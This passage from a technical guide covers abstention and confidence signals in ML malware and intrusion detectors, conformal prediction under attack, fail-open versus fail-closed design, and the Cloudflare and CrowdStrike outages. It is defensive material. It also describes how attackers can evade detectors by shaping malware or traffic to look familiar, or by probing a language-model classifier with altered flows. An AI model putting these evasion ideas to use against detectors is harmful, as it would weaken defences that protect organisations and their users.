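The first test of Transcend made unfamiliar apps easier to spot than they would be in real use, because the researchers simulated change over time by joining two collections of apps from different sources. Barbero and colleagues later compared the malware features in the training and test data, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The difference was 697 for the joined collections but averaged 190 in their own data, where the change was natural.

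Their replacement test followed the *TESSERACT* method, with about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014 and tested on those from later months, using Drebin as the classifier. They report that Transcendent outperformed the other rejection methods of its time and also worked on Windows programs and PDF files. The newest app in the test is now almost eight years old, and the study does not show how the method would perform on recent malware.

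### Measuring whether a system abstains on the right cases

A risk-coverage curve shows whether a warning signal works. The tester uses the signal to rank a detector's verdicts from most to least certain, then lets the detector abstain on more and more of the least certain ones. Risk is the share of the remaining verdicts that are wrong. The table compares a good signal with a bad one, using invented results for the same detector, which gives 1,000 verdicts, 80 of them wrong.

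| Coverage | Verdicts kept | Errors kept, good signal | Risk, good signal | Errors kept, bad signal | Risk, bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 80 | 8% |
| 80% | 800 | 32 | 4% | 72 | 9% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 55 | 11% |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 30 | 15% |

The detector makes the same 80 errors with either signal. Abstaining on a fifth of the cases halves the risk if the signal is good. With the bad signal, the errors are mostly among the verdicts that seem most certain, so abstaining raises the risk for the verdicts that remain. Abstaining at random would leave the risk at 8%.

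Herzog and colleagues summarise the curve with a measure they call E-AURC, where lower is better. It is the average risk over every level of coverage, minus the average that a perfect ordering of the same verdicts would give. For example, suppose one of four verdicts is wrong. If the wrong verdict is the least certain, the risks as coverage grows are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the average is 0.06. If it is the most certain, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. The E-AURC of the second ordering is the difference, 0.46. Confident errors raise the measure most because they stay in the accepted set at almost every level of abstention. E-AURC also depends on how many errors the detector makes, so Herzog and colleagues read it together with F1.

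Vendors may offer to fix unreliable confidence by recalibrating the probabilities, so that verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Standard recalibration applies one increasing function to all the scores. It might turn 99% into 90% and 90% into 75%, but the verdicts stay in the same order. A system that abstains on the least certain fifth of its verdicts therefore abstains on the same ones as before, and its risk-coverage curve does not change. A detector can also be perfectly calibrated and have no useful ranking, like the agent in the previous section that reported 70% confidence on every alert.

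Recalibration is still worthwhile when a probability feeds directly into a decision, such as whether a responder should act at once. But it can't fix a signal that ranks wrong verdicts above right ones.

### Ten classifiers over thirty months

Herzog and colleagues built AURORA, a framework to test how well malware detectors rank their own errors over time. Their main dataset, Hypercube, has 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained ten classifiers on the apps from 2021 and ran them on the later months in order. At the end of each month, they gave each classifier the correct labels for a fixed number of apps (50, 100, 200 or 400), usually those it was least certain about, then updated it using its developers' procedure. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, with five runs of each method.

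They tested CADE and another classifier, HCC, with two warning signals each. They also ran Transcendent in four configurations, pairing each of two detectors with each of two ways of choosing calibration examples. That made sixteen combinations of classifier and signal. For each, they calculated the results if the system abstained each month on about as many apps as it received labels for. The table shows some of the results with 400 labels a month. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and DRMD is a classifier trained by reinforcement learning.

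| Classifier and warning signal | F1 without abstention | E-AURC × 100 | Change in F1 on accepted apps, in points | Trend in F1, points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, own confidence | 43.5% | 5.41 | +0.1 | −0.93 |
| DeepDrebin, own confidence | 38.5% | 4.53 | −7.4 | −1.23 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent (cross-conformal) | 38.4% | 4.70 | +7.0 | −1.33 |
| Drebin, own confidence | 30.4% | 5.18 | −7.3 | −1.32 |
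| Drebin, Transcendent (cross-conformal) | 32.2% | 5.17 | +6.1 | −1.33 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | +4.2 | −0.81 |
| CADE, own confidence | 38.3% | 7.04 | −35.5 | −0.81 |

DRMD had the highest F1 at all four label budgets, but DeepDrebin or its cross-conformal version had the lowest E-AURC, meaning the most reliable ranking of verdicts by confidence. Of the 1% most confident DRMD verdicts, 13% were wrong, a higher error rate than for all its verdicts combined.

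An analyst who checked the 400 least certain apps each month would have seen between 17% and 31% of that month's errors, depending on the method, compared with about 12% for 400 apps picked at random. Even with the best of these methods, at least two-thirds of the errors were among verdicts that the system would have let stand.

Abstention lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen combinations at the largest budget and for ten at each of the others. It raised F1 for all four Transcendent configurations at every budget. A signal can remove errors and still lower F1, because F1 doesn't count correct "harmless" verdicts and depends heavily on the attacks caught.

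| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks missed | Error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every app | 40 | 20 | 60 | 8.0% | 0.50 |
| Abstains on 35 "malicious" and 15 "harmless" verdicts | 15 | 10 | 55 | 6.8% | 0.32 |
| Abstains on 50 "harmless" verdicts | 40 | 20 | 45 | 6.8% | 0.55 |

Both ways of abstaining remove 15 errors, but one also rejects 25 correct detections of attacks. This probably explains the results for Drebin. Drebin's own confidence and the cross-conformal version of Transcendent rank errors almost equally well overall. But Transcendent compares each malicious verdict with other malicious apps, so it should be less likely to reject a detection merely because malicious apps as a group lie near the decision boundary.

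A fall in F1 on the accepted apps does not mean the whole defence got worse. If analysts spend time checking the 25 withheld detections, they will probably confirm most of them. If the withheld apps go to users unchecked, those detections are lost. Herzog and colleagues measured only the accepted apps, so their figures don't show whether abstention was worth it.

Monthly F1 declined for every method on this dataset, at every budget and in every run. With 400 labels a month, it fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points each month. Transcendent did not slow the decline. Its ability to separate wrong verdicts from right ones also decayed faster than that of the detectors it was built on.

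The number of abstentions was also hard to control. Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold every month to match the previous six months. Most methods still abstained less often than intended, but one abstained on 24% of apps instead of 12%. With a threshold fixed in 2022, HCC using one of its signals would have passed 38% of all apps to analysts, more than most teams could review.

### Other datasets, and what the test left out

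The results look better on older data. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three earlier collections of Android apps, where the best F1 scores were between 75% and 93%. None of the three showed the steep decline seen on Hypercube. F1 hardly changed over time on APIGraph, rose for most methods on AndroZoo and declined slightly for most on Transcendent's own collection. On APIGraph and the Transcendent data, the method with the highest F1 also had the most reliable ranking in six of the eight comparisons, so the split between good detection and good ranking is common but not universal.

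Abstention also helped more on these collections. It raised F1 on accepted apps for DeepDrebin and all four Transcendent configurations at every budget. But on AndroZoo, with a target of 400 abstentions a month, HCC's F1 fell by more than 30 points. The target was over a third of that collection's monthly apps, so the system may have abstained on most of the malware it would have detected, as well as on its errors.

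Anyone who monitors only detection scores can miss that a detector's uncertainty has stopped flagging its errors. In one AndroZoo result, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month. Over the same period, the chance that a wrong verdict was less certain than a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

These comparisons are limited to Android apps, and all the classifiers in the main test use the same kind of features. The classifiers also received correct labels immediately, which rarely happens in practice. Herzog and colleagues switched off DRMD's built-in ability to reject apps, so their result doesn't show how well that feature works. Still, Hypercube is the most recent and most carefully assembled of the four collections, so it deserves the most weight in predicting how a detector would do on new apps.

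### Errors that look familiar

CADE's distance signal had the worst E-AURC in the main test. The method relies on errors lying far from the centres of the training groups, but Herzog and colleagues found them concentrated at distances typical of the training data. Among the 1% of apps that looked most familiar, 17% of the verdicts were wrong, twice the overall rate of about 8%. The error rate among the accepted apps stayed above the overall rate until coverage reached about 35%, so a system that gave verdicts on only the most familiar third of the apps would have done worse than one that abstained at random.

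Errors are likely there because CADE's neural network learns to keep whatever separated the groups in the training data and may discard the rest. If new malware differs from harmless apps only in something the network discards, the network places it among the harmless apps, where it looks ordinary. Barbero and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a new malware family has the same measured features as harmless software. No distance measure based on those features can tell the two apart.

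An attacker can aim for this region deliberately. Malware authors already try to make their programs look like harmless software, and a program that succeeds looks both less suspicious and more familiar to the detector. In the evasion test described earlier, Atif and Ali moved attack traffic towards the harmless average, which would normally bring it closer to the harmless group too. Under CADE's formula, the best target is a point at the group's typical distance from its centre. With *m* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, a file exactly at the centre would score 4, because a distance of 0 is unusual for that group. Herzog and colleagues studied only natural change, so they did not measure how well attackers can do this.

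AURORA also tested CADE on a different task, finding wrong verdicts, whereas CADE's developers tested whether it could find items that had drifted from the training data. Distance may still be a good way to choose which files analysts should label. The CADE classifier, which received its labels that way, had the slowest decline in F1 of the ten, but it differed from the others in too many ways to attribute this to the choice of labels.

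### Conformal intrusion detection under attack

Attackers who choose which inputs a detector sees can break exchangeability on purpose. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested what this does to conformal prediction on network traffic. A language model used a description of each flow to assign a probability to each of five labels, such as normal traffic or denial of service. Li used 300 labelled flows to set a threshold, and the system then listed every label that passed it. The list was meant to contain the true label 95% of the time. The system would escalate the flow to an analyst unless the list contained exactly one label.

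Li then made random changes to features that an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent. The threshold calibrated on unaltered traffic no longer worked, but a new one calibrated on traffic with the same kind of random changes brought the rate back to about 95%. The ranges in the table cover two strengths of alteration.

| Dataset | Sets with the true label, old threshold | Sets with the true label, new threshold | True label ranked first |
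|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84–85% | 95% | 91–92% |
| Canadian collection, 2018 | 36–39% | 95–97% | 30–32% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 8–9% | 94–97% | 14–15% |

The recovery was useful only on HIKARI-2021. On the Canadian data, the average set contained more than four of the five labels. A set that large almost always includes the right answer but gives the analyst almost no information. As with recalibrated probabilities, a new threshold can't fix a model that ranks the true label too low.

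The guarantee behind the new threshold assumes the defender knows how the attacker will alter traffic and can generate examples of it. It also assumes the attacker alters traffic at random, without looking at the detector's response. Li tested a stronger attacker, who tried 20 alterations of each flow and kept the one that gave the true label the lowest probability. On the Canadian data, the share of sets containing the true label fell from 95% or more to about 87% for one language model and 76–79% for another.

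The 95% is also an average over all traffic. If attacks are 1% of flows, the system can meet the target while leaving out the right label for every attack. In Li's tests, the system included the right label only 48% to 60% of the time for some rare classes of attack, while the overall rate was close to the target. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest rate for any class to 98% on HIKARI-2021 and 94% on the Canadian data. This requires enough calibration examples of each class, so it doesn't help with kinds of attack that nobody has labelled yet.

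Li also proved a guarantee that holds against any attacker who can change only a known list of features. The defender removes those features and everything calculated from them, and the model uses only the rest. In a test on RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attack attempts changed the model's input, whereas a model with all the features failed almost completely under the same attack. Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%.

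This guarantee depends on the list being accurate. One of the five features that remained was the duration of the flow, which an attacker can surely lengthen by waiting before closing the connection. Others described the replies from the machine under attack, which depend partly on what the attacker sends. The proof is sound for the attacker Li defined, but a real one may have more freedom. Li's experiments also altered rows in a table without checking that real packets could produce the altered rows.

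### Testing a system that can abstain

A buyer can test abstention on the same cases as detection, provided they are newer than the training data. The tester should sort the verdicts by the warning signal and report missed attacks and false alarms at several levels of coverage (the share of cases the system decides), such as 100%, 95% and 90%. If abstaining on 10% of cases removes only about 10% of the missed attacks, the signal is no better at finding them than abstaining at random. The report should also show how many real attacks are among the cases the system hands over, because what happens to them depends on what service continues after it abstains.

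The test should then be repeated on attack families held out of the training data, and on attacks that specialists have altered to look normal. A distance signal may do well on the held-out families but badly on the altered attacks. Some systems combine several signals and abstain if any one gives a warning, which catches more kinds of error but sends more cases to people. Two signals that each reject 5% of ordinary traffic would together reject up to 10% of it.

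No threshold will catch errors the system makes confidently on inputs that look familiar. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time checking a random sample of the cases the system decided itself.

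## Choosing what happens when the model fails

A detector that abstains is still working, but detectors also crash, answer too late, return nonsense, or return verdicts that look normal and are wrong. The software around the model will do something in each case, even if nobody has chosen what. It can fail open (let everything through), fail closed (block everything), or fail stale (keep using the last version known to work).

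### Four kinds of failure

A detector that stops responding can't report its own failure, so something outside it has to detect the problem. Paxson's *Crash attacks* (1997) describes how Bro, a network monitor, did this. A watchdog timer checked every few seconds whether Bro was still processing the same packet as at the previous check. If so, the watchdog logged the problem and shut Bro down, and a script started a simpler program that recorded the same traffic. Nobody got real-time alerts, but analysts could examine the recording later. A detector needs a fallback like this, which shares as little as possible with the part that failed.

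To handle late answers, the calling software must enforce a deadline. Retrying, the obvious response to a missed deadline, is often harmful. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that overload often triggers retries, which tend to make the overload worse. Suppose a detector can score 100 files a second and receives 110. The queue grows until requests time out, and if every caller then tries three times, the load climbs towards 330 a second. Brooker (2021) describes the end state, in which a server completes plenty of work for callers that have stopped waiting. A dashboard will show the service as healthy unless it counts late answers as missing, as the availability target does. The caller should retry once at most, then use a check that needs less computation.

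An invalid answer is one outside the permitted range or format, and the caller should treat it as no answer. A simple check can catch invalid answers, but a caller that skips the check may act on them. For example, according to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the company's scores run from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), and 0 means that the system didn't evaluate the request. A customer whose rule blocks every score below 30 will also block requests that the system didn't evaluate.

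A wrong answer that looks valid passes every such check. On 3 December 2025, Cloudflare warned that customers might see more blocked traffic because of an incorrect bot score of 1, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025). The checks would accept that score because 1 is a valid value. To catch a mistake like this, the team can submit test requests with known answers every few minutes and watch the share of traffic in each score band. If 5% of requests normally score 1 and the share jumps to 40%, either the model has broken or a real bot attack has begun. The fallback is to stop acting automatically on the verdicts and return to the previous model. Neither method will catch an error that affects only a handful of items, so the team still needs the random reviews described earlier.

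An attacker may cause any of these failures. Paxson (1997) sorts attacks on a network monitor into overload, crash and subterfuge, which roughly correspond to late, missing and wrong answers.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between many websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score requests. A file lists the features the model uses, and a database query rebuilds it every five minutes. Cloudflare sends each new copy to its whole network so the model can keep up with new bots.

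In Cloudflare (2025), the company's own account, the trouble began with a change to database permissions. The change let users see the details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying which database it meant, so it now returned columns from the underlying tables as well, and the file filled with duplicate rows. The software could load at most 200 features, against about 60 in use, because it set aside memory for them in advance. The new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, and the account doesn't explain the gap.)

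Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one, and the same bad file made both fail in different ways. The new proxy checked the number of features, but its programmers had not written code to handle a failed check, so it crashed without returning a bot score and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic an invalid score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would have blocked real visitors too, while customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

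The fault looked like an attack because it came and went. Engineers were gradually updating the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. A good file could follow a bad one five minutes later, so the whole network recovered and then failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. The company had recently faced several very large traffic floods, and its engineers suspected another.

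| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors (the account's opening gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two internal services switch to an older proxy, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the file is the trigger, work on restoring an earlier one |
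| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The alarm went off after three minutes, but the main recovery took about three hours. Some of the safety systems added to the load. Debugging tools that attach extra detail to each error used so much processor time that responses slowed down. After the good file went out, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30.

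Some customers chose on their own to fail open. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which relies on outside measurements, found that from about 11:48 some organisations redirected visitors straight to their own servers, losing bot detection and Cloudflare's nearby copies of their pages. When the social network X did this, its network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some organisations returned to Cloudflare within hours of the repair, while others waited a day or more. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for such organisations, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

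### Using the last good file

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a pair of posts on the repairs that followed, identifies two places where better defaults would probably have spared customers. The code that read the file could have fallen back on validated defaults, though it would have lost the model's most recent adjustments. When the bot module failed, the proxy could have let traffic through with a rough classification.

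Under Cloudflare's current rule, software rejects a configuration it can't read and keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous one, bot detection fails open so that websites stay up. For other products, Cloudflare decides case by case whether to fail open or closed. It has also begun releasing these configuration files gradually.

This order is sensible for bot detection, since the model should still detect most bots using a feature file from three hours ago. But the rule only covers files that the software cannot read. A file that listed each of the 60 features twice would have stayed under the limit of 200, and the model might have loaded it and given wrong scores without any error. The software should also reject duplicate features and score some requests with known answers before it accepts a file. The old file needs an age limit, after which the alarm becomes urgent, because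 otherwise a system could run for months on a file meant to be temporary.

### When failing open is cheaper

Suppose that blocking all traffic costs *C* per minute and a successful attack costs *L*. Let *r* be the number of attacks per minute that succeed only because the filter is off. Failing open for *t* minutes costs *r* × *L* × *t* on average, and failing closed costs *C* × *t*. Failing open is cheaper when

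*r* < *C* / *L*.

With *C* = $5,000 and *L* = $200,000, the break-even rate is 0.025 successful attacks a minute, or one every 40 minutes.

Measured values of *r* are rare. *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time*, a set of slides from about 2003, gives one for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose routers automatically blocked 40 to 70 scanning machines a day. When the blocking failed, the average time to a break-in was four hours. That is about 0.004 break-ins a minute, a sixth of the break-even rate above, so failing open would have been cheaper unless a break-in cost more than $1.2 million. The figure is old and comes from a single site, but any organisation that logs its outages and intrusions could estimate its own.

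The calculation assumes that failures and attacks happen independently. An attacker who can crash the filter will do it when the rest of the attack is ready, so the rate just after a failure may be far higher than on an average day. Let *q* be the chance that someone caused the failure and will break in if the filter opens. The cost of failing open becomes

*r* × *L* × *t* + *q* × *L*.

At the Berkeley rate, opening for ten minutes costs about $8,300 plus $200,000 × *q*, while closing costs $50,000. Opening is cheaper as long as *q* is below about 21%. For a one-minute failure, the limit is only about 2%. A prepared attack may need only a few seconds, while the cost of blocking grows with time, so closing is more likely to be the cheaper choice when the failure is short. A filter could stay closed for a minute or two while it restarts and open only if the restart fails, but this doesn't stop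 an attacker who can keep the filter down until it opens.

The policy also changes *q*. Once attackers learn that a site opens when its filter crashes, crashing the filter becomes worth the effort. If the site closes instead, crashing the filter is an easy way to take the site offline. A fallback that still blocks most attacks gives both kinds of attacker less to gain from a crash.

Security catalogues tend to favour failing closed, which means blocking everything when the system fails. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* defines the weakness as falling back to a state less secure than other available options. Read strictly, this definition covers every system that fails open, because blocking everything is always an available option. It leaves out the harm from blocking legitimate users, which for a hospital's website or a payment network may be greater than the harm from letting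 attacks through.

### A website filter and a payment service

A website's owner has to decide beforehand what happens when its security filter fails. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a filter that inspects requests to a website. According to AWS's *Integrations for your Application Load Balancer*, if the load balancer, which passes requests to the site's servers, gets no response from the filter, it returns an error and forwards nothing by default. Customers can choose to fail open instead, which lets requests through uninspected. During a fault in Europe, a notice posted at 10:22 reminded customers of that option, according to the copy in IsDown's *Elevated WAF error rates*. AWS later gave 9:43 as the end of the errors, so the reminder came 39 minutes too late to help.

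The right choice can differ from page to page. If a shop's public pages bring in $5,000 a minute, they can fail open at any rate below 0.025 successful attacks a minute. Closing the staff's administration pages might cost only $2 a minute in lost work. With the same $200,000 at stake, the break-even rate for those pages is 0.00001 a minute, or one successful attack every 69 days, so they should fail closed. The shop should also plan to switch the public pages to failing closed when somebody publishes a new flaw in its software, because *r* can then rise steeply within hours.

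Payment approval offers more than two choices because the service decides each payment separately. When the bank that issued a card can't respond in time, Visa approves or declines the payment on the bank's behalf. Visa's *Smarter STIP* explains that the company traditionally did this with rules set in advance. In 2020 Visa announced a learned model that draws on the cardholder's past payments. Finextra's *Visa uses AI to reduce declined transactions during service outages* reports Visa's claim of up to 50% fewer declines in some cases. That figure doesn't measure how much fraud the model approved, so it can't show that the model decides better than the rules did.

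Suppose the service handles 1,000 payments a minute, each wrongly declined payment costs $2, and the average fraud costs $400. Since nearly all the payments are genuine, *C* is about $2,000 and the break-even rate is 5 frauds a minute, or 0.5% of payments. Criminals who notice the outage could easily exceed that. Suppose instead that the fallback approves only payments of up to $50, which make up half of all payments. Declining those would cost $1,000 a minute, and each fraud costs at most $50, so the break-even rate rises to 20 frauds a minute, or 4% of the small payments. The limit makes failing partly open much safer, but the service also needs a cap on payments per card, or a thief could split a large purchase into many small ones.

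### A ladder of fallbacks

Most systems can try several fallbacks before they have to choose between failing open and failing closed. A detector can fall back from the current model to the previous one, then to fixed rules, and finally to people. The insurer from earlier receives 200,000 attachments a day, 40 of them malicious, so about 25,000 arrive during a three-hour outage, 5 of them malicious. The detection rates for the fallbacks are invented.

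| Level | What it needs | Detection rate | Attacks missed in three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | Everything working | 95% | 0.25 |
| Previous model | A stored copy with its own feature file and settings | 93% | 0.35 |
| Fixed rules | A list of known malicious files and risky file types | 70% | 1.5 |
| Manual work | Analysts, and a queue for unread messages | Depends on the analysts | Few, but nearly all messages wait |
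| None (deliver everything) | Nothing | 0% | 5 |

Falling back to the previous model reduces detection slightly, but it helps only if the fault is in something the two models don't share. Cloudflare's old proxy, for example, read the same bad file as the new one. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent components. Falling back to fixed rules reduces detection more, especially of new attacks, but the rules can run without the model's software or data.

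Whether people can take over from a failed model depends on volume. In a three-hour outage, one analyst spending four minutes per message can read 45 of the 25,000. Holding the rest until the outage ends is still an option for email, since the messages will still arrive. If each miss costs $500, fixed rules would cost the insurer about $750 over the outage, or 3 cents per attachment. Holding everything would be cheaper only if the delay cost less than 3 cents per attachment on average. People can take over from a triage agent more easily because it has fewer cases to begin with.

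Once the model is back, it should score everything the lower levels passed while it was down. A malicious attachment found three hours late may still be unopened, and if someone has opened it, the team knows which laptop to inspect.

The system should fall back to an older version immediately but return to the newest one slowly. Cloudflare's network appeared to recover whenever a good file arrived. Requiring six good files in a row before switching back, which takes half an hour, would have kept the machines on their old file. With half of the database updated, six files in a row had only a 1 in 64 chance of all being good.

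AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* makes a serious case against fallbacks, which Amazon almost never uses because they are hard to test, hide bugs for years, and often widen an outage. In about 2001, Amazon's shopping site began to show delivery times, which each web server fetched from a local cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole site went down, and so did the warehouses, which used the same database. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing delivery times.

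AWS prefers to make the main system more reliable, or to return an error and let the caller handle it. But the caller of a security filter can only block or allow, so returning an error leaves that choice to the caller. AWS's objection to fallbacks is stronger against long series of them and against ones that nobody uses. Keeping the last good file on every machine avoids most of the objection because it adds no load on other systems during the outage, and AWS recommends sending data to machines before they need it.

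### Limits on automated responders

For an automated responder, failing open means taking no action and sending a recommendation to a person. In the earlier example, the 15-minute delay cost $5,000 per real attack. A responder that keeps acting on a broken model can cost far more. If an update made it mistake a common office program for malware, it could isolate all 5,000 laptops in a company, which would cost $500,000 at $100 per laptop.

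The responder should therefore begin with actions that someone can quickly reverse. It can quarantine a file instead of deleting it, end a login session instead of removing the account, or isolate a laptop while leaving open the connection needed to release it. If isolation cuts that connection, a technician has to visit each isolated laptop. The responder should never wipe a machine until a person has approved it.

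A cap on how many machines the responder can isolate limits the damage if it repeats a mistake. If it normally isolates two laptops a day, a cap of 20 an hour holds the loss to $2,000 before somebody has to decide whether to continue. But if ransomware reaches 200 laptops within the hour, 180 stay connected until someone raises the cap. An attacker could also use up the cap by setting off 20 false alarms first. When the cap is reached, the system should therefore immediately page someone with the authority to raise it. Servers need a separate cap, perhaps of one.

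Each block also needs an expiry time. An internet address that an attacker used on Monday may belong to a customer by Thursday, and old blocks pile up in the routers (Berkeley's carried 500 to 2,000 entries). The device that enforces the block should track the expiry time, because a crashed responder can't lift the block. Automatic expiry suits addresses better than infected laptops, which will still be infected four hours later, so for laptops the system should alert an analyst as the deadline approaches. Verdicts should expire too, because a responder that restarts with three hours of unprocessed verdicts might otherwise isolate laptops that the team has already cleaned.

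Finally, the engineer on call needs a manual stop that blocks new actions, clears the queue and reverses recent actions. It must work without the responder and without the company's usual login system. During the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare's follow-up work included adding more global switches for turning off individual features.

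### Testing the ladder by causing faults

Teams should test each level by breaking the one above it, first in an isolated copy of the system and then on a small share of live traffic. Secure Controls Framework's *Fail Secure*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, calls for systems to fail to a known state that the organisation has defined for each type of failure, which testers can use as the expected result.

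| Fault to cause | The test passes if |
|---|---|
| Stop the detector on many machines at once | An alarm sounds within a minute, and the previous model can carry the full load |
| Delay answers past the deadline | Callers stop waiting, retries stay within their limit, and late verdicts trigger no action |
| Supply an empty, oversized or duplicated feature file | The software rejects it, keeps the last good file and raises an alarm |
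| Swap in a model that scores everything as harmless | The test items with known answers expose it within minutes |
| Disable both models and the rules together | The system fails open or closed as the owner specified, and people receive the cases in order of severity |

Amazon's outage shows why testers should stop many machines together. The system would have passed a test that broke one cache, because the database could easily serve one extra web server. For the same reason, testers should combine faults with heavy traffic. They should also send harmless imitation attacks while the system is switching levels, because Bro's backup recorder missed whatever arrived between the crash and the recorder's start, and an attacker who could predict that gap could use it to avoid detection.

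Occasional drills won't show how much each level detects today. If a fallback is essential, AWS advises using it constantly in production so that it becomes as dependable as the main system. The insurer could run its fixed rules on every attachment and let the previous model decide a random 2% of them. Since the previous model detects 93% of malicious attachments and the current one detects 95%, this would miss about six more a year, at a cost of about $3,000. But the insurer would have daily evidence that the previous model still loads, runs fast enough and catches attacks. The insurer also has to update the stored copy as newer models replace older ones, and each replacement should go through the same tests before anyone relies on it.

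## Releasing updates without causing an outage

Attackers keep changing their tools, so a detector needs frequent updates, and any delay leaves customers without the new protection. But if an update reaches every machine within seconds, so does any fault in it, before anyone has noticed the problem. The usual compromise is a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of machines first and extends it to more only while health checks pass.

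Suppose one update in 1,000 contains a fault that would cost $10 million if it reached every machine. Releasing updates to every machine at once then has an expected cost of $10,000 per update. Releasing each update to only 1% of machines for the first hour avoids nearly all of that cost, provided the fault appears within the hour. By this rough estimate, the delay is worthwhile unless it leads to more than about $10,000 of extra damage from attacks.

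### Changes that skip the usual checks

Developers can change an AI security system by altering its code, replacing its model, adjusting a threshold or distributing a new data file, such as a list of features or detection rules. Software companies usually release code carefully. Cloudflare, for example, tries new software on its employees' traffic, then on free customers' traffic, then on a growing share of everyone else's. In 2025, its configuration changes skipped all of these stages and could reach 90% of its servers within seconds.

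People often release models, thresholds and data files without the usual checks because they think of them as settings. These may also change many times a day, usually for an urgent reason. But changing them can affect the system as much as new code does. For example, lowering a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 could double the number of messages it blocks.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

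CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers and includes learned models. On 19 July 2024, an update to the sensor crashed Windows machines around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault involved a file of detection rules that engineers had written to spot suspicious behaviour, and had nothing to do with the models. CrowdStrike could send out such files at any time, whereas the models came with full releases of the sensor, which had to pass Microsoft's certification tests.

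In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that supported a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type defined 21 fields that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Any rule that checked the 21st field would make the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list of values.

Until July, no rule made the sensor look for a value in the 21st field. The test rules all had a wildcard there, which matches anything, and so did the rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says that all four of those releases worked as expected. One of the two new rules in the July file had a real condition in the 21st field. A validator checked the file before release, but it was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values,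 so it approved the file.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, Windows closes that program, but the same mistake in the kernel stops the whole machine. The sensor also starts early each time Windows does, so many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't help machines already stuck in this loop, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated at the time that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike says the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

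A vendor could make the same mistake with a learned model, which also takes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order. Separate code usually extracts those inputs from each file. If that code supplies 20 values to a model trained on 21, the program may crash. If it supplies all 21 in the wrong order, the model may return meaningless scores without raising an error. A validator that relies on the same wrong description of the inputs will miss either mistake.

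CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. Automated tests now put a real condition in every field. New rules go to a test group and then to larger and larger groups, or "rings". After each group, CrowdStrike waits and checks for crashes, slowdowns and jumps in false alarms. Customers can also choose where and when to install new rules.

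Releasing the update in stages would probably have been enough to prevent most of the damage. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on one of those channels. Such activity is common on a working computer, so machines in a test group would have started to go offline almost at once.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare had another outage in early December 2025, less than three weeks after the one in November. Its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's web filter held up to 128 KB of each request in memory for inspection, and the engineers began gradually rolling out a higher limit of 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025).

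An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off. The off switch used Cloudflare's global configuration system, which sent the change to every server within seconds.

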